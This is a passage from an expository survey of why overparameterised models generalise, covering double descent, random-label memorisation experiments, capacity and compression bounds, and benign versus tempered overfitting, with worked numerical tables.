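| 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 13 | 22 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

When the variance is small, test error falls throughout as the model becomes more flexible. When the variance is large, test error rises to a single peak and then falls. Between these cases, it falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent.

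Yang and colleagues usually saw test error fall steadily, because the variance in their networks was small compared with the bias. The error had a single peak when they trained with cross-entropy on only 10,000 images. Double descent appeared when they replaced some of the training labels with random classes, because label noise mostly increases the variance. When a prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, noise with variance σ² adds σ² times the sum of the squared weights to the prediction's variance. Doubling σ² therefore doubles that part of the variance hump without changing the average prediction. Most labels in standard image sets are right, so the hump is usually too small to show in the test error.

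### Why the peak comes where the model can just fit the data

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated the peak in test error for linear regression. Their setup has n examples and p independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance σ². The squared true weights sum to r², which is also the excess error of a model that always predicts zero.

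If p is smaller than n, least squares has a single solution. If p is larger, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and Hastie and colleagues take the one with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent started from zero converges to this same solution. Write g = p/n for the number of parameters per example. As n and p grow with g held fixed, the excess error approaches

σ²g/(1 − g) if g is below 1
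r²(1 − 1/g) + σ²/(g − 1) if g is above 1

Below g = 1 the model can represent the true rule and has no bias, so all of the error is variance. Above g = 1, the n training inputs cover only n of the p possible directions. The smallest-norm solution puts no weight on the remaining directions, so on average it misses a share 1 − n/p of the signal, which gives the bias term r²(1 − 1/g).

The variance is infinite at g = 1. A single training example shows why. If the model has one input, whose value in that example is 0.1, the fitted weight is the label divided by 0.1, so a label that is too high by 1 makes the weight too high by 10. If the model has a second input, whose value is 1, the smallest-norm fit absorbs the same label error by raising the two weights by about 0.1 and 0.99, and the sum of the squared weight errors falls from 100 to about 1. With many inputs, the weights become large only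 if all the inputs are close to zero, which is very unlikely. With many examples, large weight errors come from combinations of examples whose inputs nearly cancel. Such combinations are common when p is close to n and disappear as p grows.

The table uses r² = 5 and σ² = 1. The second column gives the number of examples corresponding to each g for a model with 100 parameters.

| g | Examples for 100 parameters | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error |
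|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 111 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 91 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 50 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |

Reading the table from the bottom up shows that more data can make a model worse. Going from 50 examples to 91 triples the excess error. Between 80 and 120 examples, the fitted model does worse than always predicting zero, which has an excess error of 5.

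The values in these columns assume fixed training inputs. If we redraw the inputs too, as Yang and colleagues did, the squared bias at g = 2 falls to 1.25 and the variance rises to 2.25, but the total stays the same. This is one reason theoretical papers and experiments have reported differently shaped bias curves for the same behaviour.

The table is a poor guide to choosing a model's size, because every added parameter in this set-up comes with a new input that matters. The problem therefore changes along with the model, and the lowest error always occurs below g = 1. When a network is widened, the function to be learned stays the same. We can imitate this by keeping n fixed and supposing that a model with p inputs misses a share (1 + g)^(−1.5) of the signal. Because the inputs are independent, the missing part acts as extra noise. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the lowest excess error below g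 = 1 is about 4.93, at g ≈ 0.1. The error still becomes infinite at g = 1, but above that it falls to a slightly lower minimum of about 4.33, at g ≈ 3.5.

Hastie and colleagues found a stronger advantage when the inputs are noisy readings of a few hidden variables. Each extra input then adds information about the same variables, and above g = 1 the error keeps falling as the model grows. They also showed that a well-tuned penalty on the weights removes the peak.

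In this example, the curve peaks at g = 1 even with clean labels (σ² = 0), because the part of the signal that the model misses acts as noise. Label noise makes the peak larger.

### Double descent in model size and sample size

Belkin and colleagues named double descent in 2019. They plotted test error against the number of parameters for two-layer networks, random forests and linear regression on random features, and proposed that the textbook U-shaped curve is only the left half of a longer one. Physicists had already described the peak in test error between the two descents in simple models by 1989, and Wilson remarks that it is hardly a modern deep learning phenomenon.

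Later in 2019 Nakkiran and colleagues reported the same curve for modern convolutional networks, ResNets and transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They placed the peak where the number of training examples is close to the most that a given training procedure can fit with almost no error. This maximum depends on the training procedure as well as the number of weights. Extra data can therefore harm a deep network's performance, because more examples move the peak towards larger models, and a network that was well past the peak can end up at it. They also found a similar curve over the course of training.

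The double descent peak does not always appear in practice. Yang and colleagues note that researchers using modern architectures sometimes had to add label noise to see it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, and suggests that early stopping and similar measures may be the reason. The paper still credits double descent with making researchers rethink memorisation and the bias-variance trade-off, which seems fair. Double descent is more useful as evidence that variance need not keep rising with model size than as a warning about a practical hazard.

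### Counting effective parameters

In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argued that the second descent comes from what people plot on the horizontal axis. They repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments on trees, boosting and linear regression with 10,000 MNIST digits, and found that the method of adding parameters changes partway along the axis in each one.

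The simplest case is the decision tree, which divides the inputs into regions, called leaves, and predicts the average label in each. A single tree cannot have more leaves than there are training examples, so to add parameters beyond that point, Belkin and colleagues averaged more and more full-grown trees. Adding leaves first lowers the test error and then raises it, while averaging more trees only lowers it. Joining the two curves end to end produces double descent. When Curth and colleagues began averaging at a smaller number of leaves, the peak in test error moved or disappeared.

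In linear regression the change is harder to see. Curth and colleagues proved that, once p exceeds n, the smallest-norm fit is the same as ordinary least squares on n new features, each a combination of all p original ones and built without using the labels. The number of fitted coefficients therefore stays at n, and further inputs only improve the features. By alternating between adding fitted coefficients and adding raw inputs, they produced several peaks in test error, some at p well above n.

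They proposed a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on counting weights. Many models predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, ŷ = s₁y₁ + … + sₙyₙ, where the weights s depend on x. Define

effective parameters = n × average over the test inputs of (s₁² + … + sₙ²)

At the training inputs, the same formula gives exactly p for least squares with fewer parameters than examples, and n/k for k-nearest-neighbour averaging. In the ten-point example, the straight line uses 2 effective parameters at the training inputs and 1.8 halfway between them, while the degree-nine polynomial uses 10 and 97 respectively.

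With 100 examples, the linear model in the previous table has 100 effective parameters at g = 0.5, 1,000 at g = 1.1 and 25 at g = 5. The model with 500 weights therefore has less scatter than the one with 50. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against effective parameters for all three kinds of model, the second descent folded back and the curves were U-shaped again.

The sum of squared weights is the variance divided by σ², so this axis measures variance in different units, and any second descent caused by falling variance must turn back towards smaller values on it. The measure also leaves out bias. In the linear model, g = 0.5 and g = 2 both have 100 effective parameters, but their excess errors are 1 and 3.5. The test errors therefore lie on a family of U-shaped curves, and the number of effective parameters doesn't determine which curve a model is on. The measure is still useful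 because, for linear methods, it depends only on the inputs, so we can calculate how sensitive a model will be to noise before seeing any test labels.

Deep networks are a harder case because their predictions are not a fixed weighted sum of the labels. Curth and colleagues left this case unresolved in 2023. Their follow-up, *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024), treats training as a sequence of small linear steps. The trained network's predictions are then approximately a weighted sum of the labels, so the same measure can be applied. The group tested the approach on a few selected examples and did not claim a general result.

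Wilson argues that the same explanation covers linear models and networks, and shows double-descent curves for a linear model and a ResNet-18 side by side. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that double descent is largely a variance effect and is consistent with the classical decomposition, but notes that the linear formula leaves out the features a deep network learns during training. Hastie and colleagues' model uses features given in advance, whereas a network that changes its features as it trains can change both its bias and its variance in ways that the ratio of parameters to examples does not describe.

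## Networks that predict well and can also fit random labels

Networks that build their own features during training are hard to analyse with formulas, but we can experiment on them. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues took image networks that classify real photographs well and trained them on random labels, which carry no information about the images. The networks fitted these labels too. This was a problem for most of the theories used to explain the networks' good predictions, because those theories applied just as well to a network that had learned nothing useful.

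### Random labels and random pixels

The group gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images a label drawn at random from the ten classes. They kept the learning rate and other settings from training on the true labels, and used no weight penalty, dropout or data augmentation. Two of their four networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks that slide small filters across the image. The other two were fully connected, with one or three hidden layers of 512 units.

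Inception, which has 1,649,402 weights, reached 100 per cent training accuracy on the random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78 per cent, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. The network with three hidden layers also fitted every label, while AlexNet fitted 99.82 per cent of them and the network with one hidden layer 99.34 per cent. These three networks had test accuracies between 9.8 and 10.7 per cent.

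With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling but then fell quickly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. The networks also fitted images with shuffled pixels and images of Gaussian noise. They began to fit these random images sooner than they fitted real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because photographs from one class resemble each other, which makes it harder to give them different labels.

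In a further test, the group replaced only a share of the labels with random ones. The networks fitted the whole training set at every share, and the test error rose steadily with the share, up to 90 per cent. At intermediate shares, the networks therefore learned from the remaining correct labels while also fitting the wrong ones.

ImageNet is much larger, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. When these images were given random labels, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.20 per cent of them without any tuning for the new task. It classified 0.11 per cent of the test images correctly.

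### Turning the regularisers on and off

Perhaps regularisers stop a network that can memorise anything from memorising real data. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training on the true labels with and without them. Weight decay penalises large weights, and random cropping trains the network on shifted pieces of each image. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Training accuracy was at least 99.8 per cent in every case.

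| Network | Crops and weight decay | Crops only | Weight decay only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 89.05 | 89.31 | 86.03 | 85.75 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | – | – | 83.00 | 82.00 |
| AlexNet | 81.22 | 79.66 | 77.36 | 76.07 |
| Three hidden layers | – | – | 53.35 | 52.39 |
| One hidden layer | – | – | 50.39 | 50.51 |

Cropping adds about 3.6 points when used alone. Weight decay changes the result by −0.3 to +1.6 points. Batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer within a batch, adds 3 to 4 points, although its inventors did not design it as a regulariser. Architecture has a much larger effect. Without any regulariser, Inception beats the network with three hidden layers by 33 points, though the two have almost the same number of weights.

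The regularisers have a larger effect on ImageNet. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, the original paper, also records the best test accuracy reached during training, as a guide to what early stopping could achieve. These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the test images to choose the best moment.

| Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Best during training |
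|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 92.18 | 77.84 | – |
| yes | no | no | 92.33 | 72.95 | – |
| no | no | yes | 90.60 | 67.18 | 72.57 |
| no | no | no | 99.53 | 59.80 | 63.16 |

Without regularisers the error rate rises from 22 to 40 per cent, a difference that matters in practice. Still, the unregularised network's accuracy of 59.80 per cent is far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. The correct class is among its top five answers 80.38 per cent of the time, close to the 83.6 per cent of the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. On CIFAR-10 the group saw no potential gain from early stopping.

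Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisers can improve predictions but are neither necessary nor sufficient for good ones. The evidence that they are not necessary is in the right-hand column of the first table. They also did not prevent memorisation, which is the evidence that they are not sufficient. The ImageNet network still fitted 91.18 per cent of its random labels with both dropout and weight decay on, and 87.81 per cent with weight decay alone. The conclusion about sufficiency holds only for the strengths that people normally use. A heavy enough penalty stops any network from fitting noise, and AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random CIFAR-10 labels.

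### Why capacity bounds say nothing here

Classical learning theory explains good predictions through uniform convergence. If a class of models is limited enough, then with high probability the training error is close to the test error for every model in the class at once, so a model with low training error must also predict well. The closeness depends on the capacity of the class. VC dimension is one measure of capacity, and Rademacher complexity is another. To compute the latter, attach a random sign sᵢ = ±1 to each training input and find the model h in the class, with outputs of ±1, that agrees with the signs best:

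R = average over random signs of the largest value of (s₁h(x₁) + … + sₙh(xₙ)) / n

A class with a single model has R = 0, because its agreements and disagreements cancel on average. A class with one model and its exact opposite has R of about 0.8/√n, or 0.008 for 10,000 examples. A class that can match every pattern of signs has R = 1. For two-way classification, and with R averaged over draws of the inputs, the theory guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

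test error ≤ training error + R + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The random-label experiment comes close to measuring the Rademacher complexity R, and it gives a value near 1. When R = 1, the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 100 per cent. The VC dimension of such networks is also too large to give a useful bound.

Restricting the class to the networks that training reaches does not help, because those include networks that fit random labels. On random CIFAR-10 labels, the generalisation gap is 90 percentage points. A bound on the gap that depends on the architecture, the training method and the number of examples, but not on the labels, must therefore be at least 90 points to be true, whatever measure of capacity it uses. It has the same value for the real labels, where Inception's gap is between 11 and 14 points.

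Uniform stability has the same defect. It measures how much the loss on any example can change when we replace one training example, in the worst case over datasets, so it too ignores the actual labels. A network that memorises random labels is not stable in this sense, because removing an image from training changes its prediction from certainly right to probably wrong. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (Katende, 2026) shows that stability does explain good predictions when the effect of swapping one example stays small throughout training. It also sketches a proof that stability cannot explain every case, because in some linear problems the smallest-norm interpolating model predicts almost as well as possible even though swapping one example still changes some of its predictions substantially.

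Noisy labels are a further problem for classical bounds, which shrink towards zero as the data grow. If a model fits noisy labels exactly, the gap between its training and test error never falls below the Bayes error. Belkin, who made this argument for kernel methods, cautioned that the random-label experiments alone do not rule out bounds that depend on the labels, such as those based on the margin by which a network gets its training examples right. Researchers therefore put most of their effort into label-dependent bounds.

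### Bounds that use the trained weights

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured how theoretical bounds on test error change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST until the output for the correct digit exceeded every other output by at least 10 on 99 per cent of the images. The test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training images, while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the test error falls to less than a third of its previous value and the bounds rise more than sixfold. The bounds rise because they depend on quantities that grow with the data, such as the distance the weights have moved from their starting values. These networks were trained on one example per gradient step, and the bounds behaved better with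 larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter then built an example in which no bound of this type can work. Every input has two parts. One part is 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The other part is a list of D random numbers that have nothing to do with the label and whose squares add up to about 32. The classifier is linear, and a single gradient step from zero adds each training input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. For a new example with label 1, the output is

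4 + a random term with standard deviation of about 32√(n/D)

If D is 1,024 times n, the standard deviation is 1 and the classifier is wrong on about three in 100,000 new examples. On a training example with label 1, the irrelevant numbers match their own copy in the weights, so the output is about 4 + 32 = 36. Reversing the signs of the irrelevant numbers in every training example changes this output to about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets the entire reversed dataset wrong.

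The reversed dataset is as probable as the original. Uniform convergence lets us ignore a small set of unlucky datasets, but the set must be the same for all models, and one containing the reversed version of every dataset would be far too large. So at least one classifier remains together with a dataset that it gets entirely wrong. Its test error is near zero and its error on that dataset is 100 per cent, so the bound on the gap between them must be almost 100 points. This is true even if the class contains only the accurate classifiers that training produces from typical data.

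Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in an ordinary ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on a 1,000-dimensional sphere of radius 1 from points on one of radius 1.1. When they moved each training point onto the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of the moved points. Yet its error on new points kept falling as the training set grew. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny fluctuations around the training points.

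The result is limited to networks trained without explicit regularisation, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work with weight decay. In the linear example, setting the irrelevant weights to zero gives a different classifier that is just as accurate and has a good bound, but that bound does not apply to the original classifier.

### Which fit gradient descent chooses

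Another approach leaves the class of models alone and asks which of the many perfect fits training returns. For a linear model there is an exact answer. As explained earlier, gradient descent from zero ends at weights w that are a combination of the training inputs. Let v be any other weights that fit the data. Both give the same prediction yᵢ on every training input, so (v − w)·xᵢ = 0 for all i. Since w is a combination of the xᵢ, it follows that (v − w)·w = 0, and therefore

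‖v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v − w‖²

When a linear model can fit its training data perfectly in many ways, gradient descent from zero reaches the fit with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose there is one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and label 5. Gradient descent from zero reaches the weights (1, 2), with squared norm 5. The weights (5, 0) also fit, with squared norm 25. Gradient descent would stay at (5, 0) if it started there, so the preference for small norms depends on the starting point.

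This implicit bias seems to work well in practice. On MNIST, a Gaussian kernel fitted exactly to the raw pixels has a test error of 1.2 per cent, and adding a weight penalty doesn't improve it. On CIFAR-10, a penalty lowers the error of the earlier kernel on randomly filtered images only from 17 to 15 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues called the smallest-norm idea "only a very small piece of the generalization story". When they preprocessed the MNIST images with wavelet filters, which respond to edges, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error halved to 0.6 per cent.

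The two norms belong to different sets of features, so a defender can fairly object to comparing them directly, but the question then becomes which features to choose. In the example above, suppose we measure the second input in units ten times as large, so that it is 0.2 instead of 2. The smallest-norm fit is now about (4.81, 0.96), or (4.81, 0.096) in the old units. Each fit has the smallest norm in its own units, but for a new example with inputs 0 and 1 in the old units, the original fit predicts 2 and the new one predicts about 0.096.

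It is also unclear how much of neural networks' preference for weights that predict well comes from the optimiser. Wilson cites experiments by Geiping and colleagues in which gradient descent on the full dataset did nearly as well as descent on small random batches. That rules out batch noise as the main cause, but not gradient descent itself. Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until a network had a low training loss, and the resulting networks predicted about as well as trained ones. Wilson argues that weights which fit the data and predict well vastly outnumber those which fit and predict badly, so an optimiser would need a strong bias towards the bad ones to find them.

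### Memorising rare examples

The accounts so far treat fitting every label as something that needs excusing. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that low error may require it. Feldman measures how far a model has memorised the label of example i by

(chance of predicting yᵢ after training on all the data) − (chance of predicting yᵢ after training without example i)

An example's memorisation score is the probability that a network predicts its label correctly when trained on that example, minus the probability when the example is left out of training. For a network that fits random ten-way labels, the score is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Averaged over examples and training sets, the score equals the generalisation gap, which is about 14 percentage points for Inception trained on CIFAR-10's true labels without regularisers.

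Now suppose that each class consists of many types, such as different birds seen from different angles, and that a few types are common and a great many are rare. Some types will appear in the training set exactly once. If the learner can't work out the label of such an example from the others, it has to memorise it or guess. Memorising an example of a very rare type gains almost nothing. But if the type makes up about 1/n of the source, memorising it gets the whole type right. The learner cannot tell the two cases apart from a single example, so the best policy is to memorise both. The expected cost of failing to fit one such example is the expected frequency of a type that has appeared once:

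τ = average of α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ / average of α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹

where α ranges over the possible frequencies of a type. Feldman's example has 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, with the i-th most common type having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only one of their type, and τ is about 0.47/n. A classifier that guesses among ten classes on those examples gets nine tenths of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to an unavoidable error of about 15.

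The argument extends to some mislabelled examples. If an example is the only one of its type, its label is the best available guess for that type, though it may be wrong. If the type has many other examples, the learner can infer the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one can do harm. Feldman attributes the random-label results to methods that people have tuned to memorise aggressively, because benchmark datasets have few wrong labels and many rare types.

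Arpit and colleagues found regularisers that made networks worse at fitting random labels without making them worse at the real task, an apparent counterexample. Feldman points out that almost all of those networks were still memorising, since they fitted the true training labels nearly perfectly but reached at most 78 per cent test accuracy. Only two of the regularisers left some true labels unfitted, and with those, networks that were less able to fit random labels also had lower test accuracy. Feldman and Zhang later tested the theory directly and found that removing the memorised examples from the training set significantly reduced accuracy. They also found many pairs of unusual training and test images that look alike, where the network classifies the test image correctly only if it was trained on the matching image. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*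 (2025) extends the idea to new combinations of rare features.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets, and that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong. The theory is also narrower than the question Zhang and colleagues raised. It explains why a good learner should fit isolated examples, but not why fitting a wrong label among many similar examples often does little damage.

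How much a model has memorised does not answer that question. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proves that all interpolating models store the same amount of label noise. Anyone who has the model and the training inputs can recover every training label, so the model must contain whatever part of the labels the inputs don't determine. In Nikolaou's test problem, with 4,096 examples and a Bayes error of 15 per cent, this comes to about 2,400 bits. But the excess error was 0.1 per cent for a model designed to keep what it memorised from affecting new predictions, 0.5 for a random forest, 12.5 for the nearest-neighbour rule and 13.1 for a full-depth decision tree. Excess error was higher for models whose predictions at new inputs changed more from one training set to the next. This variation is close to the variance described in the previous section.

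### Is simplicity the explanation?

Wilson maintains that deep learning never required rethinking generalisation, because a bound that is decades old already separates real labels from random ones. Before seeing the data, give every possible model h a prior probability P(h), with a total of at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

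The penalty depends on the prior probability of the model that training returned, not on the size of the class. One useful prior favours models with short descriptions. If a compressed file of C bits can store the model, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a file of 10,000 bits gives a penalty of 26 percentage points. A network that has fitted 50,000 random ten-way labels needs a file of at least about 166,000 bits, because the labels contain that much information. Its penalty is over 100 points, so the bound rightly guarantees nothing.

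This meets Zhang and colleagues' standard that a good measure must distinguish real labels from random ones. It can also give fairly tight guarantees. Wilson cites a 2022 bound by Lotfi and colleagues, which shows with at least 95 per cent confidence that a network with millions of weights has an error of no more than 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. PAC-Bayes bounds are similar but use a distribution over good models instead of a single model. Wilson adds that this behaviour is not unique to neural networks. A Gaussian process, a probabilistic form of kernel regression, also fits partly random CIFAR-10 labels exactly, and its predictions worsen just as gradually as more labels are randomised.

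Nagarajan and Kolter had already shown that PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly useless in their linear example. In Wilson's terms, this happens because the classifier contains more random numbers than there are training examples, so no short file can reproduce it. The old theory therefore covers networks that compress well, but some accurate models do not compress well.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object more fundamentally to the appeal to simplicity itself. Classical theorems link the gap to the capacity of a class of models, whatever the data look like. In the newer explanations, training tends to produce simple individual models, where "simple" means a small norm, a smooth function or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links any such property of a single model to good predictions. These properties also aren't fixed, since a different encoding can make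 a short description long, just as the change of units above altered which fit had the smallest norm. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor.

One objection to Wilson's bound is that it is tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior. Wilson can answer that the prior need not be correct for the bound to hold, since a bad choice only makes it looser, and that anyone can measure the size of the compressed network. Both points seem right. After training, we can use the bound to certify that a particular network will predict well. But the bound doesn't explain why training on photographs produces a compressible network when training on random labels does not. Explaining that requires some fact about photographs.

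Researchers still dispute why networks that can fit random labels predict well on real data. Wilson points to work by Goldblum and colleagues, who argue that many kinds of real data have short descriptions and that networks, especially large ones, favour solutions with short descriptions. Even convolutional networks, designed for images, have a provable bias that helps on tabular data. Teney and colleagues disagree that this preference is useful everywhere, and found that ReLU networks are close to ideal for image classification but not for tabular data. Batterman and Woodward attribute the networks' success to the statistics of natural images, such as correlations that follow power laws. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard explanations specific to one kind of data as a retreat from a general principle, though perhaps a sensible one. They also cite a 2022 result by Shamir that makes a universal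 explanation unlikely, since it shows that a method that can fit noise harmlessly on one learning problem cannot do so on some others.

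## When fitting the noise does little harm and when it ruins prediction

Shamir's result means that no interpolating method is safe on every learning problem, so we need to know which methods stay accurate on which data. Researchers usually compare them by finding the limit of the test error as the training set grows and the noise level stays fixed. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) sorted the possible limits into three kinds in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*.

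| Outcome | Limit of the test error in regression | Limit with K equally common classes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The Bayes error | The Bayes error |
| Tempered | Finite, but above the Bayes error | Above the Bayes error, but better than guessing |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | 1 − 1/K, the same as guessing |

A benign fit has not overfitted in the limit under the definition used so far, but the names benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting are now standard. They apply to a procedure that returns a model for every training set size and may change with that size, for instance by widening the network. Copying the nearest neighbour's label is tempered, and its excess error in regression approaches σ². Fitting a polynomial of degree n − 1 through n points is catastrophic.

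*Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir, 2025) uses a stricter definition. In the 2022 scheme, a regression rule that memorises the training labels and predicts zero everywhere else is tempered because its error is finite, even though it would do just as badly with no noise. Under the stricter definition, a method is tempered only if the harm from overfitting shrinks to zero as the noise does, and catastrophic if, on some problem, its error stays above a fixed level however little noise there is. This seems the better definition, since "tempered" is meant to describe harm in proportion to the noise.

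### How far the noise in each label spreads

What a perfect fit costs depends on how far the error in each label spreads to the predictions around it.

Suppose the inputs are evenly spaced on a line, close enough together that the true curve is nearly straight between neighbours. Joining the dots predicts (1 − t)y₁ + ty₂ at a fraction t of the way from one point to the next, so label noise of variance σ² gives the prediction a variance of σ²[(1 − t)² + t²]. Averaged over t, this is 2σ²/3. Adding more points brings the dots closer together but doesn't change the average, so the overfitting is tempered.

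A model can follow the true curve everywhere except for a tent-shaped spike at each training input, which reaches the label and returns to the curve within a fraction w of the gap to the next input. The same calculation then gives an excess error of 2wσ²/3, or 0.067σ² when w = 0.1. If w shrinks towards zero as the data grow, so does the excess error, and the fit is benign.

Fitting the training data perfectly does less harm in higher dimensions. In ten dimensions, the equivalent of joining the dots is to divide the space into simplices, the higher-dimensional version of triangles, and predict the label at each point from a weighted average of the labels at the eleven corners of its simplex. The excess error falls to σ²/6 because averaging more labels cancels more of the noise.

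A benign fit must have some kind of spike at the training inputs. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) proves that when the training error and the excess error both go to zero, the model's squared distance from the true function averages the noise variance σ² at the training inputs and almost nothing elsewhere. For example, if σ² = 1 and the excess error is 0.01, the predictions can differ from the true function by more than 0.5 on at most 4 per cent of inputs.

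Barzilai and colleagues studied an old classification rule that can produce all three outcomes. Every training point votes for its own label with a weight of 1/distance^β. At a training point, that point's own vote is infinite, so the rule fits every training label exactly. In d dimensions, the number of points within a given distance grows as the d-th power of that distance, so the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour is roughly proportional to i^(1/d) and its vote to i^(−β/d). The table shows how the votes divide among a million training points.

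| β/d | Share of the nearest point | Share of the nearest 1,000 points | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 99.9% | Tempered |
| 1 | 7% | 52% | Benign |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 3% | Catastrophic |

At β = 2d, the nearest point has more weight than all the others combined, so a flipped label determines the prediction throughout the region around it. At β = d/2, distant points carry most of the weight, and the rule misses the local structure of the data. At β = d, nearby points still carry much of the weight, but no single point dominates except very close to itself. Devroye and colleagues proved in 1998 that overfitting is benign in this case. Barzilai and colleagues proved that it is tempered for every larger β, with an error at most roughly proportional to the share of flipped labels, and that for every smaller β it is catastrophic for some targets. These results hold in any fixed dimension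 d.

### Hiding noise in many weak inputs

A linear model cannot fit a noisy example with a narrow spike, but if it has far more input features than training examples, it can fit the noise with little harm to its predictions. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) describes when this holds for the exact fit with the smallest weight norm.

Suppose the label depends on one strong input, with variance 1 and a true weight of 1, plus noise of variance 1. Another N weak inputs, each with variance s², are independent of each other and of the label. We have n = 100 examples. Each entry in the kernel matrix of the weak inputs comes from multiplying two examples' weak inputs together and adding up the products. For an example paired with itself, the sum is about Ns². For two different examples, the products mostly cancel, leaving a sum of around s²√N in size.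 The matrix is therefore close to Ns² on the diagonal and close to zero elsewhere.

A penalty on the squared weights also adds a constant to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, so the strong input gets nearly the same weight as in regression with a penalty of Ns². The weak inputs fit the rest of each label, which is mostly noise. A new example's weak inputs are almost unrelated to those of any training example, so the fitted noise barely affects the new prediction, adding about σ²n/N to the excess error when N is much larger than n.

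| Weak inputs | Variance of each | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.0 |

With only 200 weak inputs, the model can't spread the noise across enough weights to keep it from harming predictions. With 10,000 inputs of variance 1, it can, but the implied penalty of 10,000 shrinks the weight on the useful input from 1 to about 0.01, and the model loses the signal.

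For the general case, sort the independent directions in the input by their variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … and define two effective ranks for what is left after the first k:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}
R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

Both measure how many directions share the remaining variance. If the remaining directions are all equally strong, both ranks equal their number, and if one direction dominates, both are close to 1. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a fixed constant. If k* is small compared with n, the noise contributes an excess error of

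σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

up to constant factors in both directions. The k* strong directions behave as in ordinary regression and cost about σ²/n each, and the remaining directions absorb the noise at a cost of σ²n/R_{k*}. In the first row of the table, k* = 1 and R₁ = 10,000, so the formula gives 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. There is a separate condition for keeping the signal, which is that r₀ must be small compared with n. In the last row r₀ is 10,001, a hundred times the number of examples.

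For fitting the noise to do little harm, the variances of the input along different directions have to fall slowly enough for many directions to share the noise, yet their sum has to stay small. If the data have infinitely many directions and their variances don't change with n, the number of training examples, this is barely possible. Among variances of the form 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), only α = 1 with β > 1 works. It is much easier if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n. Even variances that fall exponentially then work if every direction gets a small extra variance, as long as the total extra variance is small compared with n and not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues regard this as the typical case. Their theorem assumes that the input is a linear mixture of independent components, which isn't true of the features of a neural network, even a very wide one.

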